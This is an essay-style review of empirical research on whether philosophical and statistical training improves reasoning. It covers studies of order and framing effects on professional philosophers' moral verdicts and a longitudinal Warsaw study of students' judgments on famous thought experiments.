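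### Rules that people carry with them

Chess lessons and memory exercises don't teach a rule for solving mathematics problems. But people who learn an explicit rule can sometimes apply it to subjects their lessons never mentioned, which is the strongest evidence against Thorndike's pessimism.

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which says that a larger random sample is likely to resemble its population more closely. The 347 participants were adults and high-school students from suburban New Jersey. One group read about the rule and watched an experimenter draw samples of gumballs from an urn. A second group worked through three examples, a third did both, and a control group had no training. The session took about 25 minutes.

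Everyone then wrote answers to everyday problems. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes a day, wins on the right-hand one and decides it is better, although an old man who has played both for years has told him the opposite. A good answer is that the old man has a much larger sample. The control group used statistical reasoning in 42% of their answers, compared with 56% for people who had learned the rule, 54% for those who had seen the examples and 64% for those who had done both. Another group read only a one-sentence definition and a brief example and reached 44%, so a brief mention of the rule was not enough to produce the larger gains.

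All three training examples were about objectively measurable things, such as sports results. But people who studied them improved just as much on problems about chance devices, like Keith's, and about personal impressions, such as which college a student would like.

The trained groups had a hint, though, because their instructions said that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. This removed part of Kilov's first obstacle, noticing which tool to use, but the results still showed its effect. Across all groups, people reasoned statistically on 75% of the problems about chance devices but only 33% of those about personal impressions. When they did reason statistically, the quality of their reasoning did not differ significantly between the types of problem. People seemed able to apply the rule to almost any problem, but they noticed its relevance much more readily in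 some problems than in others. In a separate experiment, Fong and colleagues also found some benefit from statistics courses when they tested people completely outside the course setting.

In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) examined whether years of study have similar effects. They tested new graduate students in four fields at the University of Michigan and tested them again two years later. One part of the test covered statistics and research methods, including their use in everyday situations. Another covered conditional reasoning, or reasoning about statements of the form "if *p*, then *q*".

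The table shows the average gain in each group, divided by the standard deviation of the individual gains. These figures follow from the test statistics Lehman and colleagues report, and they are not comparable with the effect sizes for chess and music. If individual gains follow a bell curve, a figure of 1.10 means about 86% of the students improved, and 0.33 means about 63% did.

| Field | Students tested twice | Statistics and methods | Conditional reasoning |
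|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | 1.10 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 87 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Law | 77 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.33 |
| Chemistry | 18 | below 0.24 (not significant) | below 0.24 (not significant) |

The pattern matches what students learn in each field. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with small samples and misleading comparisons. Lawyers deal instead with permissions and obligations, which have an if-then form. According to Lehman and colleagues, chemists have little need for either kind of reasoning. General verbal reasoning, which the test also measured, improved by only 4% to 14%, and by similar amounts in all four fields.

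Selection is less of a worry here than in a comparison of experts with novices, because the same people took the test twice. Practice doesn't explain the gains, since other students who retook the test after six weeks did no better. The chemistry group was small, but a partial replication at the University of California, Los Angeles, also supports the explanation. Psychology students there improved less on average, because more of them were in areas close to the natural sciences, such as physiological psychology, where scores changed little.

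Some explicit rules seem not to transfer to new problems at all. Imagine four cards showing A, B, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which must you turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back? Few people give the correct answer, A and 7. The logic is the same when checking that every receipt for more than $20 has a signature, but people easily see that they must look at the large receipts and the unsigned ones. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a course in logic did not improve performance on such puzzles, but a short lesson about obligations did. The rules that helped were abstract enough to cover many subjects but close enough to everyday purposes for people to see when they applied. This result is a problem for philosophers who expect a logic course to improve reasoning everywhere.

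I think these findings are compatible with the failure of chess and music lessons to make children cleverer.

A rule such as the law of large numbers is an element that many problems share, so it can transfer between them even under Thorndike's theory. The students learned to use particular rules but did not improve their general mental ability.

### Whether philosophers get the feedback they need

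Jonathan Weinberg, Chad Gonnerman, Cameron Buckner and Joshua Alexander questioned in *Are Philosophers Expert Intuiters?* (2010) whether philosophical training improves judgments about cases at all, which is a more basic issue than how widely a skill spreads. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess players get prompt, clear feedback on a vast number of cases, and they reliably outperform novices. Clinical psychiatrists, financial advisers and long-term political forecasters lack such feedback and generally do no better than novices.

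Philosophers seem to belong with the second group. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack soon finds out whether she was right, but no later event will reveal whether Smith knew that the man who would get the job had ten coins in his pocket. Weinberg and his colleagues concluded that no empirical evidence supports the claim that training improves philosophers' intuitions. Steve Clarke later drew the stronger conclusion that philosophers' intuitions are very unlikely to be accurate.

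Bach (2019) gives three replies in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*. The first is that the research on feedback mostly concerns predicting events, intervening in them, or sorting things into existing categories, whereas philosophers try to explain what the categories are. Philosophers can judge a theory by how simple it is and how much it unifies, which is also feedback, though different from the kind a nurse gets.

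Second, many of the studies in which experts do badly compare them with statistical formulas rather than with novices. A formula with three variables was better than the parole board's four-stage procedure at predicting which Pennsylvania prisoners would reoffend. But someone had to work out which variables to use, and philosophers are usually still at that stage.

Bach's third reply is that experts do some things well even without direct feedback. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the individual features they had recorded did. Bach adds that experts are good at judging the importance of rare events, imagining what would happen in hypothetical situations, and noticing when problems that look different share a structure. People can learn to see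 such structures by comparing cases, without feedback.

The replies work better for building theories than for judging cases. Deciding whether Smith has knowledge closely resembles sorting an item into a category, and a theory that neatly unifies our verdicts may do so even though the verdicts are mistaken. Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. The Hodgkin's study did not compare the doctors with laypeople, and the fire commanders whom Bach cites as skilled at imagining outcomes can presumably see whether their plans work. Bach claims only that research on other experts gives no good reason to deny that philosophers have better intuitions than novices.

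Philosophy students do get one kind of quick feedback on their verdicts. A student who thinks Smith has knowledge will soon hear that her teacher disagrees. But this trains her to agree with philosophers, which makes her more accurate only if they are right.

### What to expect from philosophers

The research suggests that skill at recognizing familiar patterns should be specific to one kind of problem, while explicit rules of inference may transfer more widely. A student who has studied many Gettier cases should become quicker and more consistent in her verdicts about knowledge, whether or not those verdicts are correct, and should gain little that helps with population ethics or Newcomb's problem. But if she learns from Newcomb's problem to separate what an act causes from what it is evidence for, she may be able to use the distinction in ethics, or in deciding whether vitamins explain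 why the people who take them live longer.

The first half of the prediction has more support than the second. Evidence that skill is narrow comes from many fields, whereas evidence that rules transfer comes largely from Nisbett and his collaborators, who mostly used problems with answers that experts agree on. Even a rule that transfers may require knowledge specific to the problem. For example, someone who knows to look for a counterexample to average utilitarianism still has to think of a case like the population in agony.

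A hint should therefore make a large difference. Students who have learned to look for counterexamples in epistemology should do better than other students on a new problem in ethics if someone reminds them of the method, but may do no better without the reminder.

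## Experiments on professional philosophers

Research on nurses, chess players and parole boards gives only indirect evidence about how philosophers judge thought experiments, but several teams have tested philosophers directly. These tests grew out of a dispute about philosophical method. From the early 2000s, experimental philosophers, who study philosophical questions with surveys and experiments, found that ordinary people's verdicts on thought experiments change with factors that should not matter, such as the order of the cases. Some experimental philosophers concluded that such verdicts are too unreliable to support philosophical theories.

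*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) describes the expertise defence as the most popular reply to experimental criticism of philosophers' reliance on case judgments. The defence claims that training makes philosophers' case judgments more reliable than other people's. Its supporters argued by analogy that the general public's poor intuitions about infinity are no reason to distrust mathematicians. Critics rejected the comparison on the grounds that philosophers lack feedback on their judgments, but both sides could agree that experiments on philosophers were the way to settle the matter.

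### Looking for verdicts that move

Experimenters have no answer key for philosophical cases, so they cannot mark individual verdicts right or wrong, but they can still detect some mistakes. They give half of the participants one version of a case and the other half a version that differs only in something irrelevant, such as the wording. If the two halves tend to give different verdicts, some people must be judging wrongly, whichever verdict is correct. The experimenters then check whether philosophers' verdicts differ less between the two versions than other people's do. The method misses some errors, since a group that gave the same wrong verdict on both versions would appear to make no mistakes.

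If training makes people's verdicts steadier, the three views differ on who should be steadiest on moral cases. On the general-capacity view, any trained philosopher should be steadier than a chemist, and a specialist in ethics should have little advantage over a specialist in metaphysics. On the subfield view, the ethicist should be steadier than both the metaphysician and the chemist. On the bundle view, she should be steadier only on problems she has worked on. Comparing specialists with other philosophers would therefore be most informative, but most of the experiments compare philosophers only with people outside the discipline.

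### The order of two cases

Suppose a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In a case called Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the boxcar's path. Most people think pushing is worse than diverting the boxcar.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such pairs of cases to philosophers and two comparison groups. People who read Switch first tended to accept diverting the boxcar and then condemn pushing. People who read Push first condemned pushing, and many of them then judged diverting the boxcar just as bad. The table shows how many people in each group gave the two acts the same rating on a seven-point scale.

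| Group | Read Switch first | Read Push first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The order in which somebody reads about the two acts cannot affect whether they are equally bad. Yet it changed philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, and the same was true of those with a background in ethics. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. The results were similar when people compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and when they compared snatching a life vest from a drowning person with failing to offer one.

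The order of the cases also seemed to affect what philosophers thought about general principles. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing that end. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than diverting the boxcar. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when the order of two pairs of cases encouraged them to see a difference within each pair, but 28% did when the order discouraged it. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. He suggests that part of philosophers' skill is finding principles to justify verdicts they reached for other reasons.

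In a larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate this effect on principles. Philosophers endorsed the doctrine 59% of the time after reading Switch first and 62% of the time after reading it second. But the new questionnaire dropped some of the earlier cases and added others, and only 66 philosophers took it under conditions close to the original ones, so it is still unclear whether the effect is real.

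The order of the cases again affected participants' verdicts. The study compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. On a scale where 7 is extremely bad, participants rated diverting the boxcar 3.2 on average when they read Switch first and 4.2 when they read it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Philosophers' ratings shifted no less than other people's, although the study had a 95% chance of detecting even a small advantage for philosophers.

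Time to think did not reduce the effect of order either. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, with instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49. They were also less likely to rate the two acts equally, so the extra thought seems to have changed some verdicts.

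### Specialists and other philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared the 104 philosophers who specialised in ethics with the rest. Among the specialists, 26% rated the two acts equally when they read Switch first, and 56% did when they read it second. Among the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. Order therefore changed this share by 30 percentage points for the specialists and 10 for the other philosophers.

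This is weak evidence that studying ethics makes people *less* steady, because the contrast fell just short of statistical significance and was one of many comparisons, some of which would look striking by chance. With a group of this size, the study could also have missed a modest advantage for specialists, but a large advantage would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

The result is awkward for the subfield view if training in ethics is expected to steady moral verdicts. It is also awkward for the bundle view, because the fifth of the philosophers who called themselves experts on trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect were as affected by order as the rest. The result doesn't support the general-capacity view either, because philosophers as a whole were no steadier than other academics. In the 2012 study, order shifted the verdicts of people outside universities by a similar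 amount, which is evidence against the possibility, allowed by Williamson's account of everyday judgment, that all academics share the relevant ability.

A simpler explanation is that philosophical training does not produce this kind of steadiness. If so, there is no skill here to classify as broad or narrow, and any of the three views could still be right about other parts of philosophical competence.

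Specialists give different verdicts from other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study by Machery in which philosophers' judgments about what words refer to varied with their subfield. This could be because specialists see something others miss, because they have learned to agree with their colleagues, or because people who give certain verdicts choose certain subfields.

### Saving and dying

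The 2015 study also varied the wording of a choice. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 of them, while a riskier programme has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Other participants read the same kind of choice described by the number of deaths, so they were told that 600 people would die under the safe programme.

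Among philosophers, 79% preferred the risky programme when outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when they were described as people saved. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who said they already knew about such framing effects were no less susceptible, and neither were the 13% who claimed expertise on the subject.

The wording may be relevant after all. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same influence on the second such case participants read, but choices in that case were closer to an even split. They also think experts would have known the numbers were meant to be exact.

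### The problem with familiar cases

Philosophers have usually met trolley problems long before they take part in an experiment. Rini argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that this makes the results hard to interpret. Someone who has taught a case for years should report her usual answer, and the order of the questions cannot affect an answer she settled on years ago, even if that answer was biased to begin with. If the order does affect what philosophers say, some of them cannot be reporting settled answers, and the experimenter has to explain why.

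Rini considers several explanations. Some participants may have lied about their qualifications or paid little attention. Others may never have formed an opinion, or may know that their opinion wavers. A philosopher who knows this can avoid basing her theories on that opinion, and its instability then does little harm. Rini therefore distinguishes between having better intuitions and making better use of them. She also points out that the experiments do not show that most philosophers are susceptible to order effects. She estimates that order changed what 42% of philosophers said about double effect.

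But that figure is a minimum. It is the difference between two groups, so it would understate the number of philosophers affected if order pushed some one way and some the other. Rini accepts that a philosopher cannot tell by introspection whether she is one of those affected.

The 2015 study was partly a response to an early version of Rini's paper. Of the philosophers who took part, 77% said they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, and 40% said their opinions on them had been stable. The order of presentation affected both groups as much as it affected other philosophers. Rini was not persuaded that the question about stability had identified the right people, since few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable. She would rather test philosophers who rely on particular verdicts in their work and consider those verdicts reliable.

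Philosophers who have worked on a particular problem may well be less swayed by the order of the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they would not expect order to sway Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem. If only such specialists were steady, that could reflect a problem-specific skill, as the bundle view holds, but it could also reflect memory. Rini's point applies here too, since a person who remembers her answer will repeat it whether or not she judged the case well in the first place. To find out whether specialists have a skill, researchers need to test them on cases that are new to them.

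### You or Jim

In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) varied who acts in a story. A traveller arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the rest if the traveller kills one. Half of the participants read that the traveller was "you", and half that he was called Jim.

Among 40 undergraduates, 19% thought that they themselves would have an obligation to shoot, but 53% thought that Jim would. Among 62 philosophers the pattern was reversed, with 36% thinking that they themselves would have the obligation and 9% thinking that Jim would. In a second experiment, 49 philosophers said it was permissible to divert a trolley 89% of the time when asked about themselves and 64% of the time when asked about a man called John, whereas undergraduates in an earlier study had been more permissive about John. If these results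 are right, training changes people's verdicts without making them more stable.

However, the percentages for Jim's case correspond to only about ten philosophers in one group and three in the other. A follow-up study found the effect again, but Horvath and Wiegmann found no sign of it in philosophers or laypeople in a much larger experiment, and they mention another failed replication. The effect is therefore too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

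Even if the effect is real, it provides little evidence for or against the subfield and bundle views. Tobia and colleagues did not test ethicists separately, and they accept that their results do not challenge the view that only ethicists are experts on moral cases.

### Knowing a lot about free will

Job titles are a crude measure of expertise, because a philosopher of physics may know no more about free will than an interested economist. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) instead measured what people knew about a single problem.

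The problem was whether people can be free and morally responsible if earlier causes determine everything they do. Compatibilists say they can. Earlier studies had found that extraverted people are more likely to agree with them, although being extraverted is not evidence about free will. Participants in Germany completed a personality questionnaire, judged a case in which everything is determined, and answered ten true-or-false questions about the academic debate. One question was whether the trolley problem is about two trains on a collision course. Participants lost a point for each wrong answer, which was meant to discourage guessing.

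People who knew more about the debate leaned towards incompatibilism, and their knowledge accounted for about 9% of the variation in their verdicts. But this knowledge did not remove the influence of personality. Warmth, one component of extraversion, accounted for about another 5%, roughly as much as among people without expertise.

This counts against the idea that specialists on a problem judge it without bias. Someone who accepted the bundle view but wanted to defend philosophical expertise would hope that they do. The evidence is not strong, because the sample was small and the study did not assign people to learn about free will. Reading the literature may make people incompatibilists, or incompatibilists may be more inclined to read it.

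### Where experts did better

Horvath and Wiegmann looked for biases that philosophers might resist. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five moral cases, each with a different kind of framing. In one, a shark is swimming towards five people, and Carl can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether Carl should make the noises, with the result described either as "the five swimmers being saved" or as "the fisherman being killed".

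Across all five cases combined, the framing affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. The largest effect came from the best-known case, a version of the disease problem, and it appeared in moral philosophers too. In the shark case, the wording had a significant effect only on laypeople, which Horvath and Wiegmann consider a genuine advantage for the philosophers.

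They may be right, but the evidence for an advantage is weaker than it sounds. Finding an effect in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ. When Schwitzgebel asked whether they had corrected for testing several effects at once, Wiegmann replied that they had not, and that the result for the shark case would no longer be significant with a correction.

If the advantage is real, it is narrow. The shark case and the disease problem are both ethical cases that contrast saving with killing or dying, yet philosophers resisted the wording in only one of them. This fits the bundle view better than the subfield view. Horvath and Wiegmann similarly conclude that any successful expertise defence would have to proceed piece by piece, because nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases philosophers will resist. But they compared moral philosophers only with laypeople, so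 philosophers in other fields, such as logicians, might have done just as well on the shark case.

The same two researchers had earlier tested verdicts about knowledge. Only 3.8% of the experts in epistemology agreed that a little girl in one story knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 33.8% of laypeople, which looks like a real advantage for the experts. The study also used cases modelled on a famous story in which Henry looks at a real barn without realising that the area is full of fake ones. Textbooks say that most epistemologists deny that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, but the experts tended to say that the person in these similar cases did have knowledge.

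Either the textbooks are wrong about what epistemologists think, or the experts are wrong about the cases. Either way, the worry that philosophy students simply learn the textbook verdict from their teachers does not apply to these experts. The study again did not compare them with philosophers from other subfields, so an ability that all philosophers share could explain the coin-flip result as well as one that only epistemologists have.

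### Skill with words

Philosophers might be better than other people at handling language, which would help with every philosophical problem. Eugen Fischer, Paul Engelhardt and Aurélie Herbelot tested this idea in a study summarised in *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Words have associations that sometimes don't fit the context. "See" suggests looking at something in front of you, but a person who sees the problems with a plan needn't be looking at anything.

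Professional philosophers were better than psychology undergraduates at suppressing such associations when they did not fit the context. But the associations distorted both groups' judgments to a similar degree, and philosophers' judgments were not appreciably more accurate. Fischer and his colleagues chose to study the bias that this skill seemed most likely to prevent, so they doubt that the skill protects philosophers from other biases.

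Sensitivity to words is the best candidate in these experiments for a general philosophical skill, since people use words like "see" and "know" throughout philosophy. But it may not come from studying philosophy. Professional philosophers are older than undergraduates and have spent many more years in education, and people who are sensitive to words may be more likely to choose the subject. The result also shows that a person can have a skill relevant to every branch of philosophy without giving better verdicts.

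### Expertise in something other than verdicts

The experiments may have tested the wrong skill. The philosopher Jennifer Nado finds it odd that the debate focuses so heavily on intuitions, because philosophers do much more than collect them. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, quote her view that philosophers' expertise lies in assessing and criticising verdicts, and in rejecting them or explaining them away when appropriate. On this view, philosophers could be excellent at their work even if their initial intuitions about a case are no better than anyone else's.

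Nado does not think this rescues the expertise defence. A philosopher who is good at working out what follows from a verdict may not notice that the verdict was produced by the order of the cases. But her point matters for the question of generality, because almost all of these experiments test judgments about cases. They provide very little evidence about how well philosophers reconstruct arguments, find objections or build theories, the parts of competence that seem most likely to carry over from one problem to another.

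Egler and Ross go further and reject the assumption that philosophers have a single set of skills they can use everywhere. They argue that different verdicts come from different mental processes, each with its own biases. Judgments about what other people know seem to depend on the ordinary ability to work out what is in someone else's mind, and people who use it tend to forget that others lack information they have themselves. Judgments about pushing someone in front of a trolley seem to depend on emotion. Guarding against bias in one kind of judgment therefore takes a different skill from guarding against it in the other.

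This is close to the bundle view, but it divides the skills differently. Egler and Ross warn that the processes may not match the branches of philosophy, since moral considerations can also influence whether people say someone knows something. An ethicist and an epistemologist might then need the same skill for some of their problems, and two ethicists might need different skills.

They add that philosophers use thought experiments for different purposes. In a Gettier case, the verdict serves as evidence against a theory, so bias in the verdict directly weakens that evidence. Newcomb's problem is meant to show that two incompatible answers are both attractive, and they do seem to be. In a newspaper poll with more than 31,000 votes, 53.5% chose one answer and 46.5% chose the other. A philosopher can waver between them and still understand the problem. Philosophers also use thought experiments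 to ask which features of a case produce a certain verdict, and whether those features give any reason to trust it. Someone with unsteady verdicts might still be very good at this.

Egler and Ross use the example of J. L. Austin's reply to an old argument about perception. A. J. Ayer argued that because a straight stick looks bent in water, the viewer must be directly aware of something other than the stick. Austin replied that such arguments rely on words like "looks" and "appears". Saying that a stick looks bent to someone usually implies that they are inclined to believe it is bent, but Ayer needed the words to describe only how things seem. In later experiments, Fischer and his colleagues found that readers make this inference even where the context rules it out. Egler and Ross conclude that Austin's method protects philosophers from one bias in one line of inquiry.

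The example shows that a philosopher can detect a bias by careful analysis, but not that philosophers usually do. Ayer was also a leading philosopher, and Bertrand Russell had used much the same argument before him. The experiment on words like "see" is better evidence about the profession as a whole, and it found that philosophers were not protected from the bias.

Evidence about how well philosophers handle arguments is scarcer. In a 1991 study, the psychologist Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than people such as teachers and parole officers. But she tested only five philosophy students and didn't compare philosophers with different specialties. A better test would give ethicists and epistemologists the same set of flawed arguments, half from each field, and see whether each group is better at finding the flaws in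 arguments from its own field.

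## Whether learning one philosophical problem helps with another

Experiments that compare professional philosophers with other people can't show how anyone's judgment changed during training. Bartosz Maćkiewicz, Katarzyna Kuś and Witold Hensel of the University of Warsaw questioned the same students for three and a half years while their courses introduced one famous case after another. If learning about one case helps with others, the students' verdicts on cases they hadn't been taught should change too. The results, published in 2023, showed little sign of this. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?*, the researchers suggest that philosophers may have no special skill at judging cases and may simply have accepted the standard verdicts on some of them.

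### Ten cases, seven times

The study followed 226 students who began in autumn 2017 or autumn 2018, at an average age of 20. Some studied philosophy. The others studied cognitive science and served as a comparison group, to show any effects of growing older or attending university. All the students received the same questionnaire at the start of each of their six semesters and again the following autumn.

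The questionnaire contained ten stories. After each one, students answered a question, usually with yes or no, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the answer and the rating into one score, so a "yes" with confidence 4 became +4 and a "no" with confidence 2 became −2. They then estimated how much each group's average score changed from one questionnaire to the next.

Most philosophy students took the same courses in their first two years, so the researchers knew roughly when they would meet each case.

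| Case | Question | When the philosophy courses covered it | Change among philosophy students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gettier | Does someone know a thing if their justified belief is true by luck? | First semester, in depth | Large move towards "no" |
| Fake Barns | Does someone looking at a real barn, in an area full of fakes, know it is a barn? | First semester, in depth | Switch from "yes" to "no" |
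| Truetemp | A device in a man's brain gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he has no idea it is there. Does he know the temperature? | Not covered | Small |
| Gödel/Schmidt | If Gödel stole his famous proof, does his name refer to him or to the real author? | Second and third years | Move towards "to him", in the first year |
| Twin Earth | Is a liquid water if it seems just like water but has a different chemical make-up? | Briefly in the first year, in depth later | Less confidence in "no" |
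| Harm | Did someone intentionally cause a bad side effect of their action? | A mention in an optional third-year course | One shift, in the second year |
| Violinist | Must you stay connected to a sick stranger who needs your body to survive? | Second year | Move towards "yes", then back |
| Frankfurt | Is a killer responsible if he could not have avoided killing? | A mention at the end of the second year | Move towards "yes", in the third year |
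| Experience Machine | Would you plug into a machine that gives you any experiences you like? | Not covered | None |
| Teleportation | If a faulty teleporter makes two copies of a person, is either of them the original person? | Similar cases in the second year | None |

About half of the students who answered the first questionnaire did not answer the third. If students who disagreed with their teachers had been leaving, the average verdict would have moved towards the textbook verdict even if nobody had changed their mind. But the students who left had given much the same answers at the start as those who stayed. The main results also held among students who answered at least six of the seven questionnaires.

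### What the researchers expected to see

Maćkiewicz and his colleagues compared three models, which apply the general-capacity, subfield and bundle views to verdicts on thought experiments. The Method Model predicts that verdicts in every area will change as students get better at judging thought experiments. The Subfield Model predicts that an ethics course will affect verdicts on all ethical cases. The Restricted Expertise Model predicts that only a few verdicts will change at a time.

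In all three models, the researchers assumed that training improves judgment. They did so only to see which model would do best if that were true, and they later questioned the assumption.

The results looked worst for the Method Model, because verdicts on different cases changed at different times, and several hardly changed. The Subfield Model did little better, because courses did not seem to change verdicts on every case in their own field. This left the Restricted Expertise Model, which the researchers considered very weak. It would hold even if every verdict depended on a separate skill, and being able to judge one kind of case hardly counts as a skill.

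### The ethics course

The researchers illustrate the failure of the Subfield Model with the three ethical cases. In the Violinist case, you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Judith Jarvis Thomson used the story to argue that abortion can be permissible even if a fetus has a right to life. In the Frankfurt case, a man called Frank kills a man called Furt and would have done so whatever he had decided, yet he still seems responsible. Most people refuse to enter the Experience Machine, which challenges the idea that only our experiences matter. During and after their second year, when they took ethics, philosophy students changed their verdicts on the Violinist and Frankfurt cases but not on the Experience Machine.

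This example is less persuasive than it looks. Halfway through the ethics course, students' average score on the Violinist case had risen by about one point, away from Thomson's verdict, but it had fallen back by the end of the course. The change in the Frankfurt case came between the sixth and seventh questionnaires, at least eight months after the ethics course ended. By then students had taken other courses, including some that may have covered free will.

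Some of these changes could also be due to chance. Students answered twelve questions, including three about Frank, and each answer could change over six intervals. Of these 72 possible changes, about four should appear statistically significant by chance alone. The changes in the Frankfurt case were only just significant, and only when the researchers analysed the philosophy students separately.

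The ethics course may therefore have had no lasting effect on any of the three verdicts. If so, the result doesn't show that learning in ethics is narrow, because there was no benefit to transfer from one case to another.

Another reason the Experience Machine is a poor test is that most students were confident from the start that they would stay in the real world, the answer expected by Nozick, who devised the case. Teleportation left more room for improvement, since students were fairly evenly split between saying that both copies were the original person and saying that neither was. Their verdicts didn't change even after they discussed similar cases in detail in their second year. But philosophers also disagree about teleportation, so it is hard to say which way a more skilful student would have moved.

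### The epistemology course

The first-year epistemology course is a better test of transfer, because it clearly changed verdicts on the cases it covered. After one semester, philosophy students' average score on the Gettier case fell by 1.6 points, while the comparison group's stayed roughly the same. On the Fake Barns case, philosophy students went from mostly attributing knowledge to mostly denying it.

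Truetemp is also about knowledge but did not come up in class. Philosophy students moved only slightly towards the textbook verdict that the man in the case does not know the temperature, and the researchers concluded that learning about the other two cases had carried over little, if at all.

But over the same semester, the cognitive science students, who served as the comparison group, moved 1.7 points towards saying that the man knows the temperature. The figures imply that the philosophy students moved about 0.6 points in the other direction. The gap between these changes was 2.25 points, almost the same as the gap for the Gettier case. If the philosophy students would otherwise have changed as the cognitive science students did, their courses had a large effect on a case they hadn't been taught.

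I doubt that this was transfer. A semester of learning how brains process information could make an implanted thermometer seem less strange, so the cognitive science students may have moved because of their own courses. The study can't settle why they moved, so its evidence against transfer within epistemology is weaker than the researchers' summary suggests.

Gödel/Schmidt is another awkward case, because philosophy students moved towards the textbook answer during their first year, before they reached the course that covered it. The researchers think the example may have come up in a logic course, but until the fourth semester they didn't ask students which cases they had discussed. They also consider whether some first-year skill affected verdicts about both knowledge and names, but reject this as ad hoc because such a skill should have affected verdicts about Twin Earth too. The idea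 is not completely arbitrary, since Egler and Ross had independent reasons to think that the skills behind case judgments don't follow the boundaries between subfields, but the data give it little support.

### Learning a skill or learning an answer

Maćkiewicz and his colleagues think most of the changes are more simply explained by students adopting their teachers' beliefs. They don't accuse anyone of indoctrination, but a student who has to learn the standard analysis of a case for an exam may come to accept it without much thought. This would explain why the largest changes came just after students had studied the cases in depth, and why other verdicts mostly did not change. It also fits the evidence that professional philosophers are prone to many of the same biases as everyone else.

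The Fake Barns case provides some further support. If the students had been acquiring a skill that epistemologists have, their verdicts should have moved closer to epistemologists' verdicts. But the experts Horvath and Wiegmann tested tended to attribute knowledge in similar cases, and the Warsaw students moved away from that view, towards the textbook verdict that the subject lacks knowledge.

The explanation can't easily account for the Violinist case, where students briefly moved away from the textbook verdict. The researchers accept that it leaves some of their observations unexplained.

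There is also a possibility in between. A student might learn from her teacher, through the Gettier case, that a belief doesn't count as knowledge if it is true by luck, and she could then apply this to similar cases, such as the stopped clock. To test for this, the researchers would have needed an untaught case that closely resembled a taught one. They had none, since Truetemp is about a reliable process that the man doesn't know about, not about luck. The study therefore provides very little evidence about near transfer.

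It would also help to know why students gave the answers they did. In *Argumenty czy intuicja*, Stępińska (2024) took this approach to Gettier cases, examining people's conscious reasoning and how their verdicts might shift.

### Objections to the Warsaw study

The most obvious objection from readers of Daily Nous was that undergraduates are not experts. One of the researchers replied that defenders of philosophical expertise, such as Williamson, say that some of it develops during undergraduate study. This is a fair reply to those defenders, but the skill could still take ten years to acquire, just as becoming a chess master takes more than three. Another reader thought that anyone who expects graduate study to be so different should explain why.

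Readers also objected that the comparison group, the cognitive science students, had studied philosophy. These students took 150 hours of compulsory classes in the philosophy of language and mind, which covered Twin Earth and Gödel/Schmidt. If philosophy classes improve judgment in general, the comparison group would have improved too, and the difference between the groups would understate the benefit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because philosophy students' own verdicts on the Experience Machine and Teleportation did not change either.

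One reader made a more serious objection, similar to Nado's, that yes-or-no verdicts are only a small part of philosophy. The questionnaire would record no change if a student gave the same answer about the Violinist in her third year as in her first, even if she had learned to defend it against four objections.

The repeated questionnaires could also have hidden some changes, because students saw the same ten stories up to seven times and may have remembered their earlier answers. Rini has the same worry about professionals. Small changes would also have been hard to detect. Among philosophy students, every statistically significant change from one questionnaire to the next was at least one point on a scale from −5 to +5. However, the researchers also looked for gradual trends over the whole period and found none for the Violinist, the Experience Machine or Teleportation.

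Philosophy students were less confident than cognitive science students on nine of the twelve questions. If their courses taught them this caution, they learned something general, although it is not the kind of skill the three models describe. But cautious people may be more likely to choose philosophy, or philosophy students may take such questions more seriously.

### Specialists and other philosophers

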